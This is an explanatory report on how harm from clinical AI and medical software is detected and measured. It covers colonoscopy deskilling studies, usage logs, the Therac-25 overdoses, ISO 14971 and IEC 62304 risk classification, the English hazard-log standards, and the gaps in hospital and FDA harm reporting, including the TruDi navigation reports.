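Software teams try to track effects on people. Google tells engineers to ask whether an alert definitely means that users are suffering. It also describes a database team that received so many alerts that it often missed problems that affected users. In medicine, however, the user of a drafting tool is the doctor, who may be delighted with a fluent letter that arrives in four seconds. The patient may never see the software, so a team can measure user satisfaction carefully without learning whether patients were harmed.

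### Skill when the tool is off

Clinical AI may also change how well doctors work without it. In colonoscopy, AI tools mark possible polyps on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021 (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025). The centres used the tool only on some days, so the same doctors worked both with and without it.

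The team compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. Before, doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) or a cancer in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they did so in 22.4 percent of 648. The drop was 6.0 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

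The tool's log could not show this drop because it has no entries for examinations done with the tool off. After the tool arrived, doctors found growths in 25.3 percent of examinations with AI and 22.4 percent without, so comparing only those two figures would make the tool look helpful. Both are lower than the 28.4 percent from before the tool arrived, although the difference between 28.4 and 25.3 percent could be due to chance.

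The study was observational, however, and the centres' workload changed along with their use of AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to see more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautions in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the heavier workload might explain the drop. Zhou (2025) adds in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the two groups of patients may have differed in ways the statistical adjustment missed, and that the study had no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the scope, which is when they inspect the bowel.

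It is also unclear whether the drop harmed anyone. The detection rate is a process measure. Higher rates are associated with fewer later cancers, but the team did not follow these patients to see who developed cancer. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination stayed the same.

A later trial in Norway found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3 percent of examinations before they used AI and 27.2 percent after they stopped, a difference that chance could easily explain. Among the less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9 to 36.3 percent, but the difference nearly disappeared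 when the team adjusted for which doctor had done each examination.

Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. The Norwegian trial also didn't count polyps under 5 mm. The Polish doctors may have been missing mainly small growths, since the number of advanced adenomas held steady, and the Norwegian measure would not have detected that kind of loss. The evidence for deskilling is limited, but a hospital that wants to know whether its own doctors have lost skill would need to measure their work when the tool is off.

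### What logs offer that harm reports can't

Three reports of injury from an AI tool might be alarming if doctors have used it 3,000 times and reassuring if they have used it three million times. A complete log records the number of uses, which harm reports omit and which is needed to calculate the rate of harm.

Complete counts also expose faults that nobody would think to report. At Mount Sinai in New York, Noori and colleagues logged 2,914,264 predictions of whether patients would miss their appointments. Only 2,122, or 0.07 percent, concerned evening appointments. The model predicted that patients would miss 31.7 percent of those, but they missed 58.5 percent. The team could check this easily because clinics record who turns up, but for most clinical tools, data on the outcome that matters are much harder to get.

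Logs also let engineers respond to complaints quickly. During a pilot of about three months in Bern, clinicians complained that BEACON's alarms kept going off just after patients arrived. The log showed that 16.5 percent of all alarms came in the first hour, and that these early alarms were about as frequent in patients who remained stable as in those who later deteriorated. The team stopped sending first-hour alarms to doctors before the pilot ended. Alarm counts alone can't establish whether that change was safe for patients.

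The best argument for logs is that they let a hospital act before there is more harm. If the log includes the full text, staff who learn that one letter omitted a blood thinner can search for every patient whose notes mention such a drug but whose letter doesn't. They may find patients who have stopped taking theirs but have not yet had a stroke, and who therefore wouldn't appear in harm reports.

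Logs also allow staff reviewing a case to reconstruct exactly what the model received and returned. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers and organisations using AI keep activity logs for investigators. Running the model again is a poor substitute because its answers can change. At a hospital system in San Diego, Noori and colleagues logged a language model that answered the same questions about each patient several times. When asked whether a note showed that the patient had already left hospital, the model contradicted itself at least once for 36.6 percent of patients.

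## Medical software standards that classify defects by possible harm

International standards require companies that make medical devices to work out in advance how a device could injure people, and to take more care over software that could do more damage. Harm reports and logs aren't enough because neither exists until somebody has used the product. The manufacturer of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from the 1980s, left software faults out of its safety analysis, and those faults later caused the machine to give patients radiation overdoses.

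### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 treated cancer with a beam of electrons or X-rays. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a company owned by the Canadian government, made the machine, and clinics in the United States and Canada installed eleven. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Three of the six patients died as a result, although one of them already had terminal cancer.

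X-ray treatment needs a beam current about 100 times higher than electron treatment does, because a filter absorbs most of the beam. A turntable moves the right equipment into the beam for each kind of treatment. On the earlier Therac-20, independent circuits and mechanical interlocks kept the beam off if something was wrong. AECL chose not to duplicate all of these safeguards on the Therac-25 and relied more on software.

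In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray, noticed the mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electron, as she had done many times. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and for most of that time the part of the program that controlled the beam's settings didn't check for edits. Another part, running at the same time, detected the change and moved the turntable. The beam was now set for X-rays and the turntable for electrons, and the software apparently had no check for a mismatch. Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on the timing of two concurrent processes.

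The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", a code the manual didn't explain. It also showed a dose of 6 units of radiation out of the 202 requested. Operators were used to such interruptions, and a therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. The operator pressed "P" to proceed. The intercom was broken and the video monitor was unplugged, so she didn't know that the patient had felt something like an electric shock and was trying to get up.

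His doctors had prescribed 180 rads. Later simulations suggested that he had received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads in less than a second, on a spot about a centimetre across. He lost the use of his left arm and both legs, and died five months later. The display had shown an underdose because the beam had overwhelmed the chambers that measured it, and the software gave no warning of this.

### "Impossible" overdoses

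The patients' injuries were better evidence than the display, but AECL did not accept them. In 1985 a woman in Georgia told the technician that the machine had burned her, and the technician replied that this wasn't possible. When the hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the beam could have failed to spread out, its engineers said it could not have. The clinic had disabled the printout of treatment data, so it had no record it could use to challenge that answer.

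After a Therac-25 overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL blamed a faulty switch, although it couldn't make the switch fail again. It modified the machines and told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", but it told the FDA that it could not be firm about the cause. A hospital in Yakima, Washington, then reported a patient with a striped burn, and AECL replied with two pages of reasons why the machine could not have caused it. The hospital's medical physicist later wrote that staff had believed AECL partly because of the improvement it had claimed.

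AECL's engineers said the same thing in Tyler and suggested an electrical fault. The hospital found none and put the machine back into service. Four days later the same operator made the same correction, and a second man received an overdose. He died within three weeks. The operator remembered what she had typed, and she and the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, repeated the edit until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will. An AECL engineer could reproduce it only after Hager told him to type faster.

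AECL did a safety analysis in 1983 that counted hardware faults but explicitly left out any remaining errors in the program. One branch, "Computer selects wrong energy", described roughly the right danger, but the company gave it a negligible probability of 1 in 100 billion without explaining why.

The Therac-20 contained the same bug that killed two men in Tyler, but its protective circuits kept the beam off. At the University of Chicago, fuses blew whenever a new class of students started practising on the machine, because beginners edit their entries often. Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is "a quality of the system in which the software is used", and that fixing individual bugs would not be enough. A different bug caused the last overdose, at Yakima in January 1987. After a later code inspection, the reviewers quoted in *Safety analysis of the Therac-25* still could not be highly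 confident in two of the software's functions, so AECL fitted both with interlocks that did not depend on the computer.

### From hazard to harm

The main risk standard for medical devices is ISO 14971. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2019) issued the current edition and confirmed it in 2025. The standard defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation as a circumstance in which people, property or the environment are exposed to a hazard. A sequence of events leads from the hazard to the hazardous situation, which may or may not cause harm. The table applies these terms to the first Tyler accident and to the hypothetical discharge letter that omitted a blood thinner.

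| Stage | Tyler, March 1986 | The discharge letter |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The electron beam | Wrong information about the patient's drugs |
| Sequence of events | The operator corrects a typing mistake and the software misses the edit | The model leaves the blood thinner out of its draft |
| Hazardous situation | The patient is lying under a beam that is far too strong | The doctor is about to rely on the draft |
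| Harm | Burns, paralysis and death | A stroke |

People who use the standard often disagree about which stage is which. *Hazard and hazardous situation*, a guide from the medical device consultancy Johner Institute, gives the example of a software bug that makes a program display the wrong medication, after which a patient comes to harm. The bug, the wrong display and the wrong medication are all potential sources of harm, so all three fit the definition of a hazard. The institute suggests using the word only for the last step before the hazardous situation.

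ISO 14971 defines risk as the combination of the likelihood of harm and its severity. An annex splits the likelihood into P1, the probability that the hazardous situation occurs, and P2, the probability that it then leads to harm (Outsourced Pharma, 2021). Multiplying P1 by P2 gives the probability of harm.

Suppose a drafting tool produces a dangerous draft once in every 1,000 uses (P1), and one in 50 of those drafts injures a patient (P2). The probability of harm per use is then 1/1,000 × 1/50, or 1 in 50,000. A group of hospitals that uses the tool 200,000 times a year should expect about four injured patients in that time. The developer could halve that figure by improving the model so that P1 falls to 1 in 2,000. It could instead keep the same model and add a program that compares each draft with the drug chart, which might reduce P2 by as much.

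Some analysts would put the hazardous situation later, when the man goes home without his drug. The doctor's check would then affect P1 instead of P2, but their product would be the same. *Risk-based evaluation of machine learning-based classification methods used for medical devices* puts it early, as the table does, and treats every false positive or false negative from a model as a hazardous situation. A cancer missed on a screening test, for example, is a hazardous situation that may or may not hurt the patient, depending on how the disease develops.

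In Bills and O'Leary's *Probability of Occurrence* (2023), an exchange between two practitioners on a professional forum, Dan O'Leary argues that nobody should ever use P1 and P2 in practice. He regards them as a teaching device and points out that the annex is for information and creates no requirements. He has a point, since a company rarely knows either number before a product is on sale, and AECL showed how easily a made-up probability can reassure people. But separating the two probabilities at least makes a company explain why it expects a fault to be harmless.

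Manufacturers also have to decide whether four injuries a year is acceptable, because ISO 14971 requires them to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify the level. Four deaths are worse than four rashes, and *Normalized risk-based evaluation of machine learning–based classification models* accounts for this by multiplying the likelihood of harm by a number for its severity. ISO 14971 defines risk only as a "combination" of the two, and choosing severity numbers requires a judgement about, say, how many rashes are as bad as a death.

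Unlike a harm grade, a proper risk analysis would rate the tenfold morphine error by the deaths it could cause and how often it would cause them, even if a pharmacist caught it that day.

### Three classes of software

IEC 62304, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers how companies develop and maintain medical device software. It came out in 2006, and IEC (2015) combines it with an amendment. The standard sorts software into three safety classes according to the injury it could contribute to:

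- Class A software can't contribute to a hazardous situation, or can do so only in ways that leave the risk acceptable once safeguards outside the software are taken into account.
- Class B software could contribute to an unacceptable risk of injury, but not of serious injury.
- Class C software could contribute to an unacceptable risk of death or serious injury.

The class determines how much work the manufacturer must do. For example, only class C, the top class, requires a detailed design for every unit of the program, and class A software doesn't need a documented architecture. Software belongs in class C if a bug could kill even one person, however rare the bug is.

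When manufacturers choose a class, they must assume that the software will fail, with a probability of 1. AECL did the reverse in 1983. The standard assumes failure because software doesn't wear out as mechanical parts do. A bug is there from the start and produces the same failure whenever the right conditions arise, so past reliability is a poor guide to what will happen when those conditions change, such as when an operator starts typing faster. The Johner Institute complains that manufacturers tend to overlook the explanation that this assumption is only for choosing the class. It doesn't mean that every patient will be hurt, because P2 (the probability that a hazardous situation leads to harm) and the safeguards outside the software still count.

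The 2015 amendment gave those safeguards more weight in classification. Under the original text, a manufacturer could lower the class by one step if hardware controlled the risk. Since the amendment, safeguards can also include separate software or a clinical procedure, and software that contributes to a hazardous situation can still be class A if the safeguards make the risk acceptable. The Therac-20's code might well have received a lower class than the Therac-25's, even though the two shared a bug. The amendment also added rules for legacy software, which is software already on the market without enough evidence that it was developed to the current standard. IEC also changed the introduction to say that software may contribute to a "hazardous situation" rather than a "hazard".

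According to that introduction, manufacturers have to consider harm that software causes indirectly, for example by giving misleading information that leads to the wrong treatment. A clinical AI model that only writes text can therefore still be class C. But a manufacturer could argue for a lower class by presenting the doctor's review of each draft as an outside safeguard, and the strength of that argument depends on how good the review is.

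The standard sets out how to build and maintain software but expressly excludes final validation of the device. A company could therefore follow every step and still produce a model that misses half the cancers it is meant to detect.

### A second edition, perhaps in 2029

The committee has been trying to replace this edition for years, and an earlier attempt had been withdrawn by early 2022. The next draft, released for comment in 2025, replaces the three classes with two levels of rigor. According to NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025), Level I corresponds to class A, and Level II covers both B and C. The draft would also apply to all health software, including products that aren't medical devices, such as fitness apps.

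Mannion (2025), in *IEC 62304 Edition 2*, warns that makers of class B software would face many new requirements because their software would in effect move up to class C. The draft also contains one three-page requirement specific to AI, on planning its development, and seven pages of guidance in an annex.

When Mannion wrote, the proposed publication date was August 2026. The committee then received just under 1,500 comments. In July 2026 the Johner Institute reported that a second committee draft was due within weeks, that the final draft would not come before 2028, and that publication might slip to 2029. Some members of the German committee have discussed letting manufacturers restore something like the old distinction between classes B and C within Level II. The 2015 text remains in force until the new edition is published, so companies are building language models into medical products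 under a standard that was not written for such models.

### Hazard logs and safety cases in England

England has two standards for health IT that apply whether or not a product counts as a medical device. DCB0129 is for manufacturers, and DCB0160 is for the hospitals and practices that deploy their products. The standards therefore cover the AI scribes in the National Health Service that fall outside device regulation.

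Under both standards, the organisation must appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in risk management. It must also keep a hazard log, which lists the ways the product could hurt patients and what the organisation has done about each. A safety case then gives the argument and evidence that the product is safe enough to release or use. The clinical safety officer, who has a professional registration to lose, must approve the safety case.

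Two standards make sense because the same tool can be safer in one hospital than in another. The manufacturer of a letter-drafting tool might list "draft omits a current medicine" as a hazard and add an automatic check against the drug chart. The hospital would have to consider whether its drug charts are up to date and whether the doctor on the night shift has time to read the letters.

A hazard log has little in common with the error log of a software system except the word "log".

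| | Hazard log | Error log |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | Clinicians and engineers | The software |
| When | Before release, with updates as people learn more | Each time the software detects a fault |
| Typical entry | The draft omits a blood thinner, which could lead to a stroke | 14:02, request timed out |
| What it ranks by | Severity and likelihood of harm | Technical seriousness of the fault |
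| What it misses | Dangers that nobody thought of | Wrong answers that the software returned successfully |

The hazard log and the stored drafts are most useful together. If the estimate in the hazard log is that one draft in 1,000 will omit an important drug, staff can check a sample of stored drafts to find out whether the true figure is one in 100. AECL's estimate of 1 in 100 billion went uncorrected for years partly because nobody outside the company could test it.

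The current versions of DCB0129 and DCB0160 date from 2018, before hospitals used language models to draft letters. NHS England has since begun reviewing both standards.

### Where machine learning strains the standards

In ordinary software, a wrong result usually means somebody made a mistake, and engineers can find the faulty line and correct it. A machine-learning model gives some wrong answers even when it works as its makers expected. If a company sells a screening model that detects 95 percent of cancers, the five missed in every hundred are part of the specification. IEC 62304 requires manufacturers to investigate and fix reported problems, but after one missed cancer there may be nothing to fix, and a retrained model might catch that tumour and miss another.

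Some of a model's errors are defects. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (2021) describes biased datasets and fragile models as systematic errors, much like classical bugs, because they come from a flawed design process. If most of the missed cancers are in women with dense breast tissue, the company has a defect to deal with, even if the overall detection rate is still 95 percent. IEC 62304 also defines an anomaly broadly enough to include anything that departs from "someone's perceptions or experiences", so a doctor who is surprised by an output has grounds for a problem report, although one surprising output rarely shows whether there is a pattern.

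Machine learning makes risk analysis easier in one respect. Nobody can say how likely an undiscovered bug is to appear, but a developer can estimate P1 for a model, at least for patients like those in the test, by running it on thousands of cases with known answers and measuring how often it is wrong. The developer can then weigh different errors by the harm they do. For example, two models might each read 1,000 scans. The first misses 10 cancers and raises 40 false alarms, so its accuracy is 95 percent. The second misses 4 cancers and raises 80 false alarms, so its accuracy is 91.6 percent. If a false alarm counts as one unit of harm and a missed cancer does on average 20 times as much, the first model's errors total 240 units and the second's total 160, so the second model is safer even though it is less accurate.

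P2 is much harder to measure because it depends on what people do with the output. A paper on medical devices in *Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the proceedings of a German symposium, makes this point about alarms. The alarm rate relates to how often hazardous situations arise, but it is unclear whether users respond correctly, and a manufacturer can't fully assess the harm without knowing this. The paper adds that the usability standard for medical devices requires a final test with the finished version of the algorithm or an equivalent one, which is demanding for a company that updates its model every few months.

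Users can also change while the software stays the same. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. If the doctors in the earlier example come to trust the drafting tool and stop reading its drafts closely, P2 might rise from 1 in 50 to 1 in 10, while P1 and the error log would stay the same. The hospitals would then have 20 injured patients a year instead of four.

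A better model could even lead to more injuries. Suppose the developer halves P1 to 1 in 2,000. Doctors now see dangerous drafts so rarely that they check less, and P2 triples to 3 in 50. At 200,000 uses a year, six patients would be injured, two more than before the improvement. These figures are invented, and a real hospital might see a smaller effect or none, but a manufacturer that tests only its model could not know which.

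## How harm gets reported, and how much is missed

Hospitals rely mostly on staff reports to find out how many patients a drafting tool has injured, and those reports might miss some cases entirely. Suppose the tool leaves a blood thinner out of the discharge letter for a 74-year-old man with an irregular heartbeat, and he returns seven weeks later with a stroke. The stroke is unsurprising given his age and heart condition, so the emergency team has little reason to suspect an error. Staff will report one only if someone asks why he wasn't taking a blood thinner and then finds the letter.

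### Where a report goes

When a nurse files a report in the hospital's incident reporting system, the safety staff grade it and decide whether to investigate. Many injuries are never reported, so hospitals also look for harm in other ways, such as reviewing medical records or running automatic alerts.

The hospital may then share the report with a patient safety organisation, a federally certified body that collects and analyses reports from many hospitals. A 2005 law protects what hospitals send to these organisations. ECRI, a nonprofit that evaluates medical devices, runs one with the Institute for Safe Medication Practices that has gathered more than 8 million reports.

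Many states have their own databases. According to *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (Maxwell, 2025), 26 states and the District of Columbia required hospitals to report harm in October 2018, but most required reports of only a narrow set of events. Pennsylvania is an exception and requires hospitals to report even minor incidents. CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, also requires hospitals to report certain infections and can cut a hospital's payments by 1 percent if it doesn't.

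If a medical device may have contributed to the harm, federal rules add the duties in the table, which the FDA describes in *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*.

| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline after learning of the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Deaths and serious injuries that its device may have contributed to, and malfunctions likely to cause one if they happened again | FDA | 30 days, or 5 working days if the public needs urgent protection |
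| Importer | Deaths and serious injuries | FDA and manufacturer | 30 days |
| Importer | Malfunctions of the same kind | Manufacturer | 30 days |
| Hospital or nursing home | Deaths | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
| Hospital or nursing home | Serious injuries | Manufacturer, or the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days |

Hospitals also send the FDA a yearly summary of these deaths and injuries. They don't have to report a malfunction that hurt nobody, even if it could kill a patient if it happened again. The hospital rules don't apply to physicians' offices. Clinicians and patients can report voluntarily. The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE.

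If the drafting tool isn't a medical device, as in the Dutch hospital, nobody has to tell the FDA about the stroke.

The European Union's AI Act will add a duty to report serious incidents. Article 73 gives the provider of a high-risk AI system 15 days to tell the national authority, or 10 days if somebody has died. For AI that is itself a medical device, the article covers only breaches of fundamental rights, because manufacturers already report deaths and injuries under Europe's device regulations. The duty would matter more for high-risk systems that aren't devices, which could include some software for ranking emergency patients by urgency. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk duties to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026).

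### Half of the harms were missing

*Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, a July 2025 report from the HHS Office of Inspector General, draws on a review of the records of 770 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2018. The office's reviewers found 299 harm events. The office then asked the hospitals whether each event appeared in any of their reporting or surveillance systems, and got answers about 266.

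Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that hospitals captured 94 of the 266 harm events, or 35 percent, and missed 49 percent. The inspector general couldn't tell whether hospitals had captured the other 16 percent.

In 2012 HHS OIG put the share of missed harm events at 86 percent. Hospitals may well have improved since then, but the 2012 and 2025 figures aren't directly comparable. The 2012 report covered only incident reporting systems, while the 2025 report also counted record reviews, which flagged 54 percent of the captured events, and automatic real-time monitoring, which flagged 40 percent. A hospital could therefore have captured a larger share of events in 2025 even if its nurses filed no more incident reports than in 2012.

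Staff most often missed an event because they didn't think it was harm. They saw 46 percent of the missed events as known complications or side effects, according to TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported*. For another 20 percent, they couldn't distinguish the injury from the patient's disease. For 16 percent (18 percent according to Fierce Healthcare), recording that kind of event wasn't standard practice. Staff said their systems should have caught a further 8 percent, and 4 percent happened after the patient had gone home.

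Hospitals were no more likely to capture serious events than temporary harm. Anyone who relies on harm grades therefore can't assume from these figures that a hospital will know about serious events even if it misses minor injuries.

Hospitals often took no further action after capturing an event. Of the 48 captured events on which the inspector general had enough information, hospitals had investigated 17 and made changes after 11. Levy (2012) noted in *Tracking Adverse Events* that hospitals in the 2012 report had investigated 28 of 40 reported events but changed their policies after only five. In Lean Blog's *Hospitals Still Miss Half of Patient Harm Events* (2026), the management writer Mark Graban suspects that staff stay silent less from fear than from a sense that reporting changes nothing. These figures are consistent with his interpretation.

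A single report can still reveal a widespread fault. The newsletter that carried the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority's *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patient Safety Events* (2025) also described a nurse whose pager had stopped receiving alarms for a patient with an irregular heartbeat. She tested her colleagues' pagers and found that none worked. The fault affected the whole hospital, and no other unit had noticed.

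Outside bodies learned of 12 of the 266 injuries in the inspector general's sample, not counting anything that hospitals told patient safety organisations in confidence. Maxwell found that CMS or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events, but hospitals reported only five of them. States should have received eight reports but received one, about a patient whose medicine for blood clots caused bleeding and permanent brain injury. The unreported events included two that contributed to deaths, one of them after a five-day delay before bowel surgery. Some hospitals had misunderstood the rules. Hospitals reported another seven events voluntarily.

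HHS OIG recommended that federal agencies agree on a common definition of harm. The agencies accepted the recommendation, but OIG's tracker lists it as unimplemented.

### What MAUDE leaves out

The FDA receives several hundred thousand device reports a year, and many arrive late. AHCJ's *Medical device manufacturers often delay reporting adverse safety events, study says* (2025) describes an analysis of 4.4 million reports from September 2019 to December 2022. Manufacturers filed 71 percent within the required 30 days and 9.1 percent after more than 180 days. Late reports tended to arrive in batches. Becton Dickinson said its late reports came from a review of 2 million old service records. A sudden jump in MAUDE reports can therefore come from a company clearing a backlog.

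The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns against using the reports to calculate how often a device causes harm, to track changes in that rate, or to compare devices. Many events go unreported, and often nobody has verified that the device caused the reported ones. The FDA also doesn't know how often people use each device, which is the denominator for any such rate.

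The FDA is moving these reports from MAUDE to a new system, the Adverse Event Monitoring System. In March 2026 it announced that the replacement would happen in May, although The Capitol Forum's *Capitol Forum Analysis of June MAUDE Data* (2026) still used MAUDE in July. According to *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morgan Lewis, the new system leaves reporting duties unchanged but should make it easier to graph the data and compare products. This may encourage the comparisons that the FDA warns against.

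### Reports about AI devices

Researchers who want to study AI in MAUDE have had to compile their own lists of AI devices and search for each one. Lyell, Wang and Coiera (2023), in *More than algorithms*, found 266 reports from 2015 to October 2021. (It is a coincidence that the inspector general's sample was the same size.)

Patients came to harm in 43 of these events, or 16 percent. Another 66 percent were hazards, meaning problems that could hurt somebody in different circumstances. Only 11 events, or 4 percent, were near misses. A summary on AHRQ's patient safety website says most of the events were near misses, apparently because its writer counted the hazards as near misses.

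Much of the harm had little to do with machine learning. In 23 of the 43 cases the patient received extra X-rays, usually because staff had to repeat a failed scan. In three others a moving part of a mammography machine struck the patient. Algorithm errors were the main problem in only 25 of the 266 events, while problems with the data going into the device accounted for 82 percent.

Mistakes in how people used the devices made up 7 percent of events, but 56 percent of those mistakes harmed a patient, compared with 13 percent of device problems. That suggests a manufacturer who tests only the model will miss some of the worst dangers. But people may report their own mistakes mainly when somebody gets hurt, which would make these mistakes look more harmful than they are.

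In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) looked for reports on about 950 AI devices and found 943 from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a laboratory machine that identifies microbes and a home blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of them. They caution that neither product is necessarily dangerous, since its manufacturer may simply be diligent about reporting. They also write that fewer than five devices account for more than 98 percent of reports, but their table doesn't support this.

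None of the reports gave the location of the event, and 32 percent had no date. In total, 73 percent did not state whether the person reporting was a health professional, compared with 43 percent for devices in general. Two reports were classified as deaths, both of people who used the glucose monitor, but nothing in either report indicated that the monitor was to blame.

Some faults in AI would not show up in any single report, however complete. Babic and colleagues give the example of a model that puts a patient's chance of having a disease at 80 percent. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the model may still have been right, because one in five such patients should be healthy. But if it gives 80 percent to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is badly wrong. A doctor who sees only one of those patients can't tell that the model is wrong, and so has nothing to report.

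Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, published in February 2026, gives a more recent count of at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about products on the FDA's list of AI devices. At least 115 of those reports, about 8 percent, mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming.

### When nobody knows that AI was involved

For its October 2025 newsletter, the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority looked through a sample of reports in its database for events involving AI. In most of these events the AI had helped, for example by flagging a finding on a scan that a human reader had missed. Very few reports described AI as a cause. In one of those, a new program for a monitoring device reportedly sent so many notifications that staff were slow to identify an urgent finding.

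The Authority suspects that it is missing some of the problems AI causes in Pennsylvania's hospitals, though there may be few. Its search finds a report only if the writer mentioned AI or named the product. Staff may not know that a device uses AI, and when a doctor follows bad advice from software, the mistake may not be noticed until much later. The family doctor who receives a letter that omits a blood thinner sees a hospital doctor's signature and may be unable to tell that a model wrote the draft. The Authority now asks hospitals to write "AI" in such reports and to name the software.

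ECRI's 2026 survey suggests that safety staff are often unsure too. Most of its 124 respondents were leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31 percent had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34 percent had not, and 35 percent didn't know. Nine percent said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey was small and counted respondents rather than patients, so the 9 percent is not an error rate. The 35 percent is more informative, because most respondents had jobs that require them to know about errors.

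ECRI has also added AI error reporting to its Problem Reporting Network, a free and confidential service that dates from 1972. Staff can report near misses as well as harm. ECRI investigates each report, tells the sender what it found, and issues public warnings about serious hazards. Reports can cover any AI tool used in care, so staff could report a problem with a drafting tool that the FDA doesn't regulate.

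MedStar Health, a hospital group, lets staff mark a safety report as possibly involving AI, and Duke Health, which manages more than 100 algorithms, is introducing a similar flag. In Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026), Raj Ratwani, who directs MedStar's human factors centre, calls the flag "a weak solution" because staff often blame a problem on something else. Staff also can't flag errors they don't notice, and in simulations Ratwani describes, 75 percent of physicians checking AI-drafted messages to patients missed an error in the draft.

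Duke is also having clinicians who understand AI help review some of these reports. That seems more promising, because a reviewer can look up which software was running even if the person who filed the report didn't know.

### The TruDi reports

Surgeons use the TruDi Navigation System to see where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus surgery. In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to the system. The software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses.

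TruDi had been on sale for about three years by then, and the FDA had received eight reports about it, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury. Reuters found that the FDA has received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events since the change. At least 10 people were reportedly injured between late 2021 and November 2025, most of them allegedly because the system misled surgeons about the position of their instruments. Fluid from around the brain reportedly leaked through one patient's nose, a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of another's skull, and two other patients reportedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

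Both stroke patients are suing in Texas and allege the AI contributed to their injuries. One of them claims Acclarent set a goal of only 80 percent accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify the allegations. Acclarent denies them and says it only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports show only that surgeons were using a TruDi system when something went wrong, and that there is "no credible evidence" linking the AI to any injury. Both lawsuits were ongoing when Reuters published.

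Reports rose from eight before the AI was added to at least 100 afterwards. The second period was slightly longer, but the increase is still alarming, from roughly three reports a year to 25. Nobody has published the number of operations, so we can't tell whether the rate of reports per operation also rose. Suppose, with invented figures, that surgeons used TruDi in 8,000 operations before the change and 100,000 after it. The rate would then be one report per 1,000 operations in both periods. If they used it in only 20,000 operations after the change, the rate would have risen to five per 1,000.

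Reporting habits may also have changed. Surgeons who have heard about a lawsuit or a colleague's bad experience are more likely to report a fault they would once have ignored. The FDA sometimes receives several reports about one incident, and manufacturers sometimes send old reports in batches. Artery damage and leaks of brain fluid are also known risks of sinus surgery without AI. The same surgeon performed both operations in the lawsuits, so the two strokes are not independent evidence about the device.

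Integra is right that the reports don't prove the AI hurt anyone, but reports of this kind could hardly prove it even if it had. These reports are still a good reason to investigate, and an investigator would want to know exactly what the screen showed the surgeon.

### Joining usage logs to harm reports

Logs could supply the missing number of operations. If every TruDi system recorded each operation, the software version and whether the AI features were on, the manufacturer could calculate an injury rate for each version. If the rate began to rise with one release, and only in operations with the AI on, that would be much stronger evidence than the 100 reports.

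Logs could also help hospitals find harm that nobody reported. A hospital could list every patient whose surgeon had used TruDi and search their records for strokes and fluid leaks in the month after surgery, much as the inspector general's reviewers went through Medicare records. The count would then include leaks that surgeons regarded as ordinary complications. The hospital could also list every patient with an AI-drafted discharge letter and look for those who came back. The man's stroke would then turn up even if the emergency team never saw his letter.

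The comparison could still mislead, because surgeons may turn the AI on for the hardest operations, in which injuries are more likely anyway. Detecting a change in rare injuries would also take a very large number of operations. If one operation in 5,000 causes a stroke and the AI doubles that risk, there would be about two strokes in 10,000 operations without the AI and about four in 10,000 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Hospitals would have to pool their data and agree on what to record and how to protect patients' privacy.

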